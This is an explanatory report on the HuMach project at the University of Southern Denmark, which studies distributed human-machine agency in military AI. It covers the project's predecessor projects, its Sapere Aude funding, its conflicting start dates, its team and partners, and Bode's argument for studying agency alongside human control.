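# The HuMach project at the University of Southern Denmark: origins, funding, team and timeline

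## What is HuMach, and what earlier work led to it?

HuMach is a research project on how working with artificial intelligence (AI) changes people's ability to make choices and act in war. Its full title is "Human-Machine Interaction: The Distributed Agency of Humans and Machines in Military AI". Political scientist Ingvild Bode leads the project at the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU). A public funder, the Independent Research Fund Denmark, funds it, according to the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024).

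### Weapons, advice and the loop

Armed forces use AI in autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, track and attack targets without further human intervention. They also use it in decision-support systems, which sort data, make predictions or suggest actions but leave people to act. Bode (2025) explains both in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, along with the "loop" metaphor that people in this field use to describe how far a human takes part in an attack.

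Suppose an air defence crew's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft heading for their base. A decision-support system might combine the readings of several radars into one picture, predict the aircraft's course, or recommend shooting it down, but the crew decides what to do. If the software is connected to a missile launcher, a human can be in, on or off the loop. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after an operator has considered the aircraft as a target and authorised the shot. With a human on the loop, the system can detect the aircraft and fire on it by itself while an operator supervises, perhaps with a few seconds to veto the shot. With the human off the loop, the system finds, tracks and attacks the aircraft without human oversight. Bode classes off-the-loop systems as autonomous weapon systems.

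A system that selects the aircraft and needs only the operator's approval is hard to classify. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) put this operator "on" the loop in their table of control levels, but elsewhere in the report they describe approving a launch as being "in" it. Bode's 2025 brief also defines a human in the loop by their authorising the use of force. The label probably matters less than how long the operator has to decide. Bode and Watts note that when a system works at machine speed, a required approval becomes, in practice, a time-limited veto. Much of the work that came before HuMach is about operators who formally have the final say but have very little time to use it.

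### From Kent to Odense

Nadibaidze writes in *Map of Practices* (2025) that the Center for War Studies dates from 2012 and brings together academics from political science, law, history and cultural studies. The center says its four research streams cover institutions, practices, technology and cultural representations of war.

Bode took her doctorate in international relations at Tübingen in 2013, spent two years in Tokyo as a research fellow, and taught at the University of Kent from 2015 to 2020. She was still a senior lecturer at Kent when she won the European grant for AutoNorms, which she had applied for together with SDU (Jørgensen, *European grant for political scientist*, 2019). She then moved to Denmark. She was an associate professor when SDU announced the HuMach grant in November 2023 (Jørgensen, *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode*, 2023). By August 2024 the centre listed her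 as a professor, and by January 2025 she was also its director.

### The Rowntree project

Bode's first externally funded project on the subject, "Lethal Autonomous Weapons and International Norms", began at Kent. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British grant-making charity, funded it from February 2018 to July 2021, according to the Center for War Studies' *Ingvild Bode*. A norm here means a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, which may be a law or may be unwritten. In the month the project started, Bode and her Kent colleague Hendrik Huelss published the article *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018).

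Judging by its title and output, the project seems to have studied how international norms on these weapons arise and who makes them. States had been debating lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In *Norm-making and the Global South*, which lists the Rowntree Trust as funder, Bode (2019) found that a growing number of states from the Global South took an active part in this debate and backed a preventive ban on fully autonomous systems. Bode read the debate as a sign that developing countries could make norms, whereas researchers had tended to treat them as adopting norms made by others.

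That article was about diplomats' public arguments. The Trust also helped fund the air defence study that Bode and Tom Watts, then at the University of Hertfordshire, published in 2021. It was about what militaries had already been doing for decades. European funding for AutoNorms also supported this work, so the study belongs to both projects.

### AutoNorms

AutoNorms ran from August 2020 to July 2025 on a European Research Council grant. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), a feature on the council's website, gives the amount as 1,499,759 euros. SDU's 2019 announcement gave it as 1.1 million Danish kroner, about a tenth of that, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

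AutoNorms studied how autonomous weapons change international norms on the use of force. Bode argued in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* (2020) that existing research looked at norms from the top down, starting from law and institutions. AutoNorms would work from the bottom up, starting from practices, the patterned ways in which people design, test and use weapons. Landmines show why this might matter. Armies laid them for decades before any convention dealt with them, and during that time soldiers and planners were forming a view of what was normal.

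The team planned to study such practices in the United States, China, Japan and Russia, across the military, international politics, civilian technology with military uses, and popular culture. It later added France and India. The published work focuses mostly on China, Russia and the United States. The same three countries are on the programme of the team's closing roundtable in March 2026, the European University Institute's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and changing international norms*.

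Militaries keep much of this activity secret. The researchers sat in on UN meetings, talked to diplomats and officials off the record, and read manufacturers' brochures and press releases. They also compared military systems with similar civilian ones, whose makers publish more.

The team reported its main finding to the EU in *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, which is available on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research results. States had not agreed on a specific legal norm for autonomous weapons, but the team found that one was emerging from how states design these weapons, train people for them and use them. This emerging norm treats a reduced human role in particular decisions to use force as "appropriate" and "normal".

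The principle that a few seconds of human attention are enough could take hold without anyone intending or defending it. Suppose engineers build a screen that shows an operator one recommended target to accept or reject. Instructors teach operators to answer quickly, crews work this way for years, and the next generation of engineers takes the arrangement as its starting point. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, a 2023 article, Bode makes the argument in theoretical terms, saying that collective, repeated performance makes something appear normal and can also shape ideas of what ought to be done.

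According to the team's report, later public debate did not correct this, because some states ignored their older weapons, others argued that theirs fell outside the discussion since humans operated them, and others held theirs up as "best practices".

### The evidence from air defence

Air defence systems are a good test of the claim because they are old, already highly automated and used by at least 89 militaries. A radar detects an object and works out its speed and path. The system checks these against its approved engagement zones and, in some models, against signals that identify friendly aircraft. A command module ranks the threats, and a launcher fires. An operator authorises the launch in manual mode, but in automatic mode the system can carry out the whole sequence within preset limits while the operator watches.

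Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range "close-in" weapons, such as the American Phalanx, which are a last line of defence for ships and bases. Another eleven defend wider areas, among them the Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome and Russia's S-400, and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system they traced upgrades over time and, where they could find figures, recorded how fast it reacts and how many targets it can handle at once. They used these two figures as rough indicators of how much a human operator can still decide.

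In automatic mode, several close-in weapon systems reportedly take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target, and call off the attack if necessary, in that time.

They then examined five disasters. Three involved airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988 (the Aegis system), Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 (the Buk) and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020 (the Tor-M1). In the other two, both in 2003, Patriot batteries hit friendly military aircraft. They concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, leaving them with less to do but making what remained impossibly complex. An operator who spends most of a shift watching a screen must, in an emergency, understand at once what the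 system has detected, how it has classified it and whether the system is wrong.

In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested that Iron Dome and the Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control, since they work in fairly controlled settings, fire at munitions and let a human override them. Bode and Watts replied that an override is of little use unless the operator has a working knowledge of the system, understands the situation and can question the machine's choice of target. They wanted international law to include these three conditions. They thought limits on a weapon's design and on where it is used also matter, but they called the interaction between human and machine the "decisive element".

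Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue rests on open sources, including sales material, and that manufacturers use the word "autonomous" loosely. The rules under which crews operate are mostly secret, so a system that can fire automatically may seldom do so. They call their entries indicative rather than definite. Because the five case studies are all disasters, they cannot show how often a crew catches a system's mistake. Bode told Ruigrok that failures of this kind often made people more willing to talk and produced more reports, which makes them the practical cases to study.

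It is even harder to show that a practice has become a norm. A navy with a missile six seconds away may tolerate a small human role without thinking it right. Bode and Watts respond that although experts had acknowledged the problem and militaries had changed some of their tactics, nobody had seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. This is decent evidence that states accept the reduced role. The claim that they also consider it appropriate, which the word "norm" requires, is still an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

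### AutoPractices

AutoPractices ran from June 2024 to December 2025, also with European Research Council funding. Its premise was that if practices make norms, people can change a norm by changing what they do. The Center for War Studies' project page *AutoPractices* (2024) describes the aim as translating the AutoNorms findings into political practice. Its main question was what the people who design, buy, test and use these systems can do to keep human judgement in them.

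The team put this to 49 people with political, technical, legal, military and civil society backgrounds, through surveys, interviews and two workshops, according to CORDIS. The original plan was for three workshops. The *Map of Practices* groups the answers under eight themes. Under the first, AI should support human decision-making and not reduce it to "a veto or nominal approval", which is what has happened to the air defence operator. Other themes include training, testing and feedback between users and developers. The final toolkit came out on 12 January 2026, according to the University of Southern Denmark. In June 2026, Bode (2026) drew on it in remarks at the UN, where she called for channels to pass knowledge and concerns about AI systems along the chain of command.

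The toolkit is useful as a collection of expert views, but the project did not measure whether following it gives operators more real influence. AutoPractices began about half a year after SDU announced the HuMach grant, so it cannot have led to HuMach and is better understood as a related project.

### What the earlier work left open

AutoNorms was about weapons, and above all about the moment of attack. By 2024, armed forces were also using AI well before that moment, to sift intelligence and suggest targets. Bode and Nadibaidze discussed this wider use in their 2024 essay *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*. They argued that soldiers were increasingly working with AI rather than being replaced by it. Decisions made this way would mix human and machine contributions, they said, so measuring how much control humans had lost would miss part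 of what was going on. They wanted research on the forms of shared or "distributed" agency that result.

Governments had begun to promise "responsible" military AI, but nobody had specified which forms of human-machine interaction were appropriate. More than 55 states supported a call to action at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Bode and Nadibaidze observed that most participants agreed on being responsible but not on how. Decision-support software received particularly little attention, and in 2025 Bode, Huelss and colleagues were still telling the UN that international debate about it was under-developed.

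A note at the end of the 2024 essay states directly that its thinking "forms the basis" of HuMach. The link back to AutoNorms and the air defence study is an inference. Neither the centre's project page nor Bode's interview about the award traces HuMach to them, whereas the AutoPractices team stated openly that its project was based on AutoNorms. The inference is fairly safe because Bode led or co-wrote all of this work, and in 2021 she and Watts had already identified human-machine interaction as what determines whether control is meaningful. AutoNorms still had about twenty months to run when the HuMach grant was announced.

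## Who funds HuMach, and when does it run?

HuMach's funder, the Independent Research Fund Denmark (DFF), gives out research money from the national budget. Politicians earmark some of that money for subjects such as psychiatry or the green transition. HuMach has a Sapere Aude grant, which can go to research on any subject, so Bode did not have to fit her idea to a defence programme. According to DFF's *Annual Report 2023*, the state budget included around 60 million Danish kroner for Sapere Aude grants that year, and DFF's board added around 150 million from money it could spend as it liked.

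In the same report, the board's chair, Søren Serritzlew, argues for funding research before anyone knows they will need it. His example is defence and security, where an urgent need for knowledge had been hard to imagine only four years earlier. He was not talking about HuMach, but his argument suits a project on AI in war that won its funding in the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

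### What the grant is for

"Sapere aude" is Latin for "dare to know". The grant is for younger researchers who have already done excellent independent work, and it lets them build and lead a research group. In 2023 its full name was "Sapere Aude: DFF-Starting Grant". DFF has since renamed it "DFF-Research Leader" and raised the maximum slightly, to DKK 4.45 million before overhead, according to Independent Research Fund Denmark's *Sapere Aude*.

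The rules for Bode's round are in Independent Research Fund Denmark's *Call for Proposals Independent Research Autumn 2022 & Spring 2023* (2022). Danish and foreign researchers could apply for up to four years of funding. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent qualification no more than eight years old at the deadline. The fund subtracts time spent on illness and military service, among other periods, from that age, and it subtracts double the time spent on parental leave. Bode's doctorate was about ten years old, so the fund presumably subtracted some time.

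DFF favoured applicants who had managed research or moved between institutions, and Bode had done both. DFF also expects the grant to prepare its holder to apply to the European Research Council, but the council was already funding Bode's AutoNorms project.

AutoNorms may even have slightly complicated the application. DFF's assessors ask whether a project is innovative "as opposed to expanding on already ongoing research", and DFF does not pay for work that has already begun. An applicant already running a large project on military AI therefore had good reason to stress what was new in the next one. This might explain why Bode's interview about the award does not present HuMach as a continuation of AutoNorms, though that is a guess.

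### How DFF chose the winners

Applicants had until noon on 23 March 2023 to submit a project description of at most seven pages, with a budget, a CV and a list of publications. DFF has five research councils, each made up of researchers from a broad area of science. Political science falls under the council for social sciences, which probably handled Bode's application.

Under the rules in the call, the selection went as follows:

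1. The council read the applications and picked those that would go further.
2. International experts reviewed the remaining applications, and each applicant could reply to mistakes or misunderstandings in the review.
3. The council assessed the applications again, using the reviews as advice that it was free to reject.
4. A committee drawn from across the councils interviewed the strongest applicants, partly to see whether they could explain their project to researchers outside their field.

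The Independent Research Fund Denmark (DFF) announcement of the winners, *Independent research in Denmark strengthened with 39 talented researchers*, lists the same steps in a slightly different order, with both council rounds before the expert reviews. The order in the call makes more sense, because the council could take advice from the reviews only after they were written.

DFF received 349 applications for Sapere Aude grants and awarded 39, a success rate of 11%. It had expected to award about 35. Women won 15 grants from 122 applications (12%) and men won 24 from 227 (11%). Sapere Aude grants were harder to win than DFF grants overall, as DFF funded 17% of applications across all its schemes in 2023.

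### How much money HuMach has

SDU announced Bode's grant of DKK 5.8 million on 30 November 2023. Kongpetsak (2023) reported the same day, in *DKK 43 million for 7 excellent young researchers at SDU*, that it was one of seven Sapere Aude grants to the university, worth DKK 43 million in total. The other six went to projects on subjects including breast cancer, geometry and nature in the Qur'an. HuMach's grant is slightly below the average of about DKK 6.1 million for the seven.

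The 5.8 million may not be the final sum, because DFF warned in its announcement that the amounts could change after a budget review. Its annual report lists a total of DKK 238.1 million for the 39 Sapere Aude grants of 2023, which is also about 6.1 million each, but this total doesn't show whether the review changed HuMach's budget. The November 2023 figure is therefore the best one available.

The grant of DKK 5.8 million over four years comes to about 1.45 million a year. Part of it is overhead, which goes to the university for rent, administration and other shared costs. The 2023 terms capped a grant at DKK 4.3 million before overhead and added 44% for overhead at Danish universities. Bode's grant is above the cap, so it must include overhead. Dividing 5.8 million by 1.44 gives about DKK 4.0 million for research, or roughly one million a year, and leaves about 1.8 million for overhead.

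This is an estimate, since HuMach's budget is not public, and it assumes that SDU spends all the money. DFF pays no overhead to foreign institutions, so if a partner abroad receives a share, slightly more than 4.0 million goes to research, up to the cap of 4.3 million. DTU's *Sapere Aude*, a summary of the scheme from the Technical University of Denmark, supports the arithmetic by giving the maximum with overhead as DKK 6.2 million, which equals 4.3 million plus 44%.

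A million kroner a year has to cover salaries, travel and any meetings the team holds. DFF also lets projects pay for doctoral students, including an annual fee to the university of DKK 50,000 for each student in the social sciences. It does not pay journals' open-access charges, and it expects the university to provide ordinary computers and software out of the overhead.

In the interview with Jørgensen, Bode said the grant would let her pursue this research "at a grander, collaborative scale". HuMach's grant is worth about 780,000 euros, just over half of what AutoNorms received, although the AutoNorms grant covered five years.

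### Did HuMach start in 2024 or 2025?

The Center for War Studies has published two start dates for HuMach. Its project page lists the project as running from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028, but its staff profile of Bode lists August 2025 to July 2028. Its profile of Anna Nadibaidze, a postdoctoral researcher on the project, also lists the later start. HuMach therefore lasts either four years or three, depending on which start date is correct.

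The 2024 start date is almost certainly right. The best evidence is that Independent Research Fund Denmark (DFF), in its terms for the 2023 round, required projects to start between 1 February 2024 and 1 January 2025. A start in August 2025 would have missed that deadline by seven months. DFF could perhaps have agreed to a delay, but HuMach was visibly active long before August 2025.

The centre last edited the project page on 7 August 2024, six days after the stated start, so the page alone shows only what the team planned. Later events support its start date. The team first met in October 2024, and the Center for War Studies advertised a two-year postdoctoral position on HuMach starting on 1 January 2025. In a policy brief published that January, Bode listed HuMach among the three funded projects she was leading. By the start of July 2025, the team had published a blog post, and Bode had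 spoken for HuMach at meetings in Abu Dhabi and Utrecht. All of this happened before the start date on the profiles.

It is unclear why two profiles give the later date. Someone may have copied an error from one to the other. The date may also mark when Bode and Nadibaidze moved their working time from AutoNorms to HuMach, since both profiles have AutoNorms ending in July 2025 and HuMach beginning the month after. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives some support to this second explanation, because it acknowledged only AutoNorms funding although it came out in November 2024 and deals with HuMach's subject, how people and machines share decisions in war. But Nadibaidze wrote HuMach's first blog post in February 2025, so she was doing at least some work for it by then. No source confirms either explanation.

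### From the award to the planned end

HuMach started eight months after its grant was announced, and the team did not introduce it online until January 2025. The project's account on the social network Bluesky published its first post on 6 January (HuMach, 2025). A post the next day reported that the team had first met in October 2024 at Northeastern University in Boston, where one of the project's partners works. Bode had launched the project there at a roundtable organised by the Center for International Affairs and World Cultures. The posts also pointed readers to HuMach's new website.

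| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Deadline for applications to DFF |
| 30 November 2023 | SDU announces the grant |
| 1 August 2024 | HuMach starts, according to its project page |
| October 2024 | First team meeting and launch in Boston |
| 1 January 2025 | Advertised start of a two-year postdoctoral position; last start date that DFF allowed for the project |
| 6–7 January 2025 | The team introduces HuMach on Bluesky |
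| 17 February 2025 | The team announces its first blog post |
| July 2025 | AutoNorms ends |
| August 2025 | HuMach starts, according to the two staff profiles |
| 31 July 2028 | Planned end |

In early December 2026, HuMach is 28 months into its planned 48. By the dates on the profiles, it would be only 16 months into 36, and readers would expect less progress so far. If someone started the advertised postdoctoral position on time, it finishes at the end of December.

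The project will probably end on schedule. DFF funds projects under this scheme for at most four years, and in its call it told applicants to allow time for recruiting staff because they could not normally expect an extension.

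## Who works on HuMach?

Six people have a documented role on HuMach. Bode, the principal investigator, holds the grant and is responsible for the research. The Center for War Studies' project page, last edited in August 2024, lists four partners outside SDU: Denise Garcia, Katherine Chandler, Anisa Heritage and Vincent Boulanin. It also mentions a "core team of researchers" at SDU but doesn't name them. Later sources identify Anna Nadibaidze as a member of that team, but no one else besides Bode, and they don't mention a doctoral student.

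The core team is probably small, since HuMach's budget would not pay for many full-time researchers.

### The team at SDU

Bode designed the project, recruits for it and usually speaks for it in public. In the summer of 2025, for example, she gave the keynote lecture at a Utrecht University workshop called "Who Are 'Humans' in Military AI?". According to HuMach, she also presented a paper there on control and human agency, co-written with Nadibaidze and Alexander Blanchard. Blanchard is a senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Boulanin also works, but no source lists him as a member of HuMach.

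Bode told Jørgensen that studying agency in war means combining political theory, security studies, international law, and science and technology studies (the study of how technologies and societies shape each other). The grant would let her lead a team that covered these fields. She leads the team while running the Center for War Studies, and for most of HuMach's first year and a half she also led AutoNorms or AutoPractices.

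Nadibaidze is HuMach's postdoctoral researcher. She studied at McGill University and the London School of Economics, then earned her doctorate at SDU in 2024 as part of AutoNorms. Her thesis was about why states pursue AI, with Russia as the main case. According to the Center for War Studies, she took a constructivist approach. Constructivists hold that what a state wants depends partly on how it sees itself and how it thinks others see it. Two of her articles on Russia are about its identity as a great power and its leaders' hope that technology will raise the country's status.

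HuMach concentrates on the "responsible AI" agenda of some Western states, so Russia is not an obvious case for it. But the question of why governments want this technology also applies to those Western states. A defence ministry that buys AI partly to look modern has less reason to ask how the software affects its soldiers' judgement. Bode told Jørgensen that her biggest concern was that states might not fully appreciate such consequences.

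Since her doctorate, Nadibaidze has also studied the companies that sell military AI. The Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada lists a 2025 article of hers on how American defence startups talk about algorithmic warfare and a 2026 article, written with R. Vanderborght, on virtual demonstrations of AI decision-support systems. This work covers an earlier stage than the air defence study did, when buyers are shown a polished picture of how a system and its user will work together, long before an operator has to accept or reject a recommended target.

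Her work for HuMach is more theoretical. In February 2025 she wrote the project's first blog post, on the limits of "human control" as an idea. AI Lund's *Conceptualizing the Human Role in Warfare* (2025) records an online seminar she gave on the same theme the next month. She also discussed decision-support systems and their governance in a *Q&A* with Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute.

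The Balsillie School lists Nadibaidze as a visiting scholar for September to November 2026. Her announced project there is "Assessing the Multifaceted Risks of AI in Military Targeting Decision-Making: A Preliminary Framework". The school links her research in general to HuMach, AutoNorms and AutoPractices but does not say whether the targeting project is part of any of them. It is most likely part of HuMach, since the other two ended in 2025.

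It is less clear whether Nadibaidze holds the position that SDU advertised in 2024. The Center for War Studies wanted a researcher to study how far human-machine interaction is a core concern in the responsible AI agenda, compare the policies and practices of the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and spend part of the time at SIPRI. That job was for two years, but Nadibaidze's staff profile lists a three-year HuMach position and does not mention these countries. Either someone else got the job, or she took it on different terms. The second explanation is plausible because she was already working for HuMach in early 2025, but the centre has not publicly named the person it appointed.

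### Was Qiaochu Zhang a member?

Qiaochu Zhang worked closely with Bode and Nadibaidze on HuMach's subject, but no available source identifies her as a member of the project. A search found no HuMach team page giving her role and dates.

Zhang received her doctorate in politics from the University of Manchester in 2024, after degrees from Fudan University in Shanghai and King's College London. She specialises in China's approach to AI governance and to human protection, which includes the protection of civilians by UN peacekeepers. She wrote the 2024 review of military decision-support systems with Bode and Nadibaidze. The three also wrote a 2025 article with Tom Watts on keeping human agency in AI-based military systems, from development to use.

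The European University Institute in Florence describes Zhang as a postdoctoral researcher on AutoNorms, and its biography of her does not mention HuMach. *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, the AutoNorms team's 2025 statement to the UN, also lists her among the team's five members. She shared HuMach's introductory post on social media in January 2025, but sharing a colleague's news is weak evidence of membership.

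Zhang had left SDU by 2 August 2025, when she wrote that her email address there no longer worked and gave a new one at the European University Institute. She holds a Max Weber Fellowship for postdoctoral researchers at the institute. AutoNorms had ended on 31 July, so its grant probably paid for her job at SDU.

Zhang's departure matters to HuMach even if she never formally belonged to it, because Bode and Nadibaidze lost a nearby colleague who could compare Western promises of responsible AI with what China does. At the European University Institute, she is studying how the practices of different actors inside China make up its approach to AI governance, which is similar to how AutoNorms studied weapons. But HuMach may never have planned a Chinese case, since China was not among the three countries in the 2024 job advert.

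### The four partners

The Center for War Studies states that Chandler and Heritage each take part "in her personal capacity", which normally means that a scholar contributes as an individual and does not speak for or commit her employer. The centre does not explain why it added the phrase. In Heritage's case, it is probably because she teaches at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the British Army trains its officers, and readers might otherwise think that the army had endorsed a project that examines British policy. Garcia and Boulanin have no such note beside their names, but that alone does not show that their institutions have made any commitment.

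**Denise Garcia** is a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University in Boston, where HuMach held its first team meeting. She teaches international law and has spent much of her career on arms control. She belonged to the International Panel for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons from 2017 to 2022, according to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. Her Northeastern staff page also lists her as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts concerned about military robots.

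Her book *The AI Military Race* (2023) is about how states could build a global framework to govern military AI. Northeastern University describes it as partly an insider's account of a decade of diplomacy over "killer robots". Garcia also openly advocates banning these weapons, and one of her articles in *Foreign Affairs* is subtitled "Why the United States Should Ban Them". Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, argued that the most serious long-term risk comes from putting AI into the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. Her main contribution to HuMach is knowledge of law and diplomacy, which the team needs for its work on what governments should regulate.

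**Katherine Chandler** is an associate professor at Georgetown University in Washington, where she directs the Culture and Politics programme. She has a doctorate in rhetoric from Berkeley and studies media and technology, including drones and PowerPoint. Her book *Unmanning* (2020) is about American experiments with pilotless aircraft between 1936 and 1992. According to her Georgetown staff page, *Kate Chandler*, she examines how people make life-and-death decisions when they organise a system as if nobody were controlling it.

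Many of those experiments failed. According to the publisher's summary (UBC Press, *Katherine Chandler*), the crashes draw attention to how much human action went into aircraft that people called "unmanned". Bode and Watts used accidents similarly in their study of air defence. Chandler is perhaps the closest intellectual fit for HuMach among the four partners, because the idea of distributed agency also requires researchers to look at both the machine and the people around it.

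She has also studied gender. In 2021 she wrote *Does Military AI Have Gender?* for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where she is now extending that work as a fellow. Her new research examines the ideas of human difference hidden in technical standards, international law and norms on the use of force, according to her UNIDIR profile, *Katherine Chandler*. This work could help HuMach avoid treating all humans as alike, which a project about "human agency" can easily do. An analyst, a commander and a civilian under surveillance have very different amounts of agency.

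The same profile confirms that she is part of HuMach and describes it as a three-year project. That length fits the later of the two published start dates, but the job advert gives it as four years. Bode is also a fellow in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme.

**Anisa Heritage** studies how states build, challenge and change international order. She is a senior lecturer in Sandhurst's department of defence and international affairs, according to the University of Kent's *Dr Anisa Heritage*, while the Center for War Studies calls her an associate professor. Much of her research is about China, including its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure, and she often works with Pak K. Lee of the University of Kent. One of her main concepts is ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. She has also argued in 9DASHLINE that deterrence in the Indo-Pacific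 depends as much on trust in long-term political commitments as on military strength.

None of this is about AI, so Heritage's contribution is the hardest to work out. She may help with the British case, since she works among the officers who will have to use these systems. Her interest in how states see themselves is also close to Nadibaidze's work on Russia. Now that Zhang has left, she is the only person named on the project who specialises in China, although she studies its foreign policy, not its AI.

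**Vincent Boulanin** directs the programme on the governance of AI at SIPRI, an independent institute in Stockholm that studies conflict and arms. He has written extensively about autonomy in weapons and has briefed the UN Security Council, according to SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin*. The recent publications SIPRI lists for him include a February 2026 report with N. Goussac on how armed forces can buy AI responsibly, and a separate report on the dangers that civilian AI poses to international peace.

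Boulanin is HuMach's most direct link to policy. According to SIPRI, he spoke in Geneva in June 2026 at the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, in a session on what states should do next. His institute and SDU's Center for War Studies jointly published the AutoPractices team's *Map of Practices*, and the researcher in the 2024 advert was to spend time at the institute.

Together, the partners cover most of the fields that Bode said she needed. Chandler comes closest to science and technology studies, Garcia to international law, and Boulanin and Heritage to security studies. No one obviously represents political theory. None of the six is an engineer or computer scientist by profession, which could matter when the team judges what a soldier could realistically have understood about a system's output. Little public information exists about what the partners do for HuMach, apart from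 the Boston meeting and the planned stay at SIPRI. In 2024 the centre wrote only that the project "will collaborate" with them.

### The Global Commission

Three of the six have also worked together on the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Netherlands financed the commission, and its founders planned it for an initial two years. Its purpose was to help the many groups working on military AI governance understand one another, according to Utrecht University's *Jessica Dorsey appointed as Expert Advisor for GC REAIM*.

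The commission met in Abu Dhabi on 6 and 7 May 2025. Garcia attended as a commissioner and Bode as an expert. In its post about the meeting, the HuMach team wrote that the two had represented the project, but did not report what they said. The team also did not mention Boulanin, who is another of the commission's experts according to HCSS. Later that year the commission produced a guidance report, *Responsible by Design*. HCSS announced that the commission planned to present it at an event alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

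These seats give HuMach good access. Bode told Ruigrok that years of attending UN meetings had earned her AutoNorms team enough trust to join closed expert discussions, where officials and company representatives speak more freely. But the seats also put the researchers in an awkward position, because HuMach examines the responsible AI agenda and half of its known members have helped a commission write guidance for it. Those members may find it harder than an outsider would to conclude that the whole approach is mistaken.

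## What does HuMach aim to find out, and what has it produced?

The Center for War Studies lists three objectives on HuMach's project page. The team wants to develop a concept of distributed agency in warfare, investigate how human-machine interaction affects people's "deliberative space", and identify what governance this calls for. According to the centre, researchers in international relations and neighbouring fields do not yet account for distributed agency or its consequences for war.

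Human agency is people's ability to make choices and act. It becomes distributed when it arises from the interaction of people and machines and belongs to neither alone. The project page doesn't define "deliberative space", but judging by the team's other writing, it means the opportunity people have to question and assess an AI system's output. An officer can lose this opportunity without losing any formal powers.

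The team's definition of human agency varies a little. In her policy brief, Bode borrows the phrase "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act" and adds that choices should involve reasoning. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Geneva, June 2026), she called it an intentional capacity to act and affect outcomes. The AutoNorms team gave the UN a more demanding version in 2025, which requires that people be able to understand what a system does in its context, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that guarantees responsibility. This version would be the easiest to check against a real case. But it makes responsibility part of agency, although people can make choices that nobody holds them responsible for.

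HuMach studies this by looking at practices, as AutoNorms did. The centre calls practices a "sensitising concept", a loose idea that guides where researchers look without fixing in advance what they must find. The material comes from the "Responsible AI" agenda of some Western states. The Cove, an Australian Army website, collects examples of the agenda's wording. The United States requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Much depends on how people using a system interpret "appropriate". According to AI Lund, Nadibaidze's part of the research is to investigate whether the Responsible AI framework deals with the main issues in how agency is shared.

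This choice of material could leave the team knowing much more about what governments promise than about what operators do. Governments publish their policies on responsible AI because they want people to read them, but what operators do is mostly secret.

### The argument of the 2025 policy brief

The fullest public account of the thinking behind HuMach is Bode's January 2025 brief, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

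Bode begins with the human in the loop, whose role she says can be "ornamental". Rules that require one seldom consider what that person needs, what they are bad at, or how working with a machine will influence them. The rules also focus on the last step before an attack, when other people have already chosen and prepared the data. Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from inside the American defence establishment, similarly argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI system prompts someone to approve a strike, it is far too late for human control.

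Bode then argues for talking about agency as well as control, because people who work with AI hand over some of their thinking along with physical tasks. The word "control" misses this because it suggests that a person directs and a machine obeys. An officer who uses software to rank threats does less of the noticing and comparing themselves, and the ranking affects what they think next. Nadibaidze made the point more strongly in her AI Lund seminar, arguing that interaction with machines helps to form the agency that control requires. An officer can control a system only if they can judge what it is doing, and the system may already have influenced that judgement.

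Western militaries tend to describe the relationship between humans and machines as a division of labour. A British concept note from 2018 tells designers to assign tasks according to what each is best at. Engineers have made lists of these strengths since at least the 1970s under the name "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". Bode agrees with earlier critics that the strengths and weaknesses of humans and machines change when the two work together, which the lists don't account for. For example, automation left air defence crews supervising a machine, and people are bad at that kind of vigilance.

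Bode's alternative draws on actor-network theory, an approach in science and technology studies that counts anyone or anything taking part in a process as an "actant". On this view, agency lies in the relations between people and technology, whether or not software has intentions. A machine's contribution is also partly human, because programmers choose its design and other people label its training data. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* makes the same point about the "ghost workers" who prepare data and whose contribution becomes invisible.

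Bode places practices of human-machine interaction on a spectrum from human agency to machine agency, according to how much scope each leaves people or the machine to decide. Because these are practices rather than systems, the same software can appear at several points on the spectrum, and researchers could follow a practice as it moves over time.

### An illustration: one analyst, two shifts

This example and its numbers are invented. An intelligence analyst works an eight-hour shift with a decision-support system that proposes 12 buildings as targets. Every attack requires her approval, and she has 40 minutes for each building.

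The software has flagged one house because a known fighter's phone was there on four nights. The analyst watches drone footage, reads a report that the software did not use and calls a colleague who knows the district. The colleague tells her that the fighter's parents live in the house with several children. She rejects it and approves the other 11 buildings.

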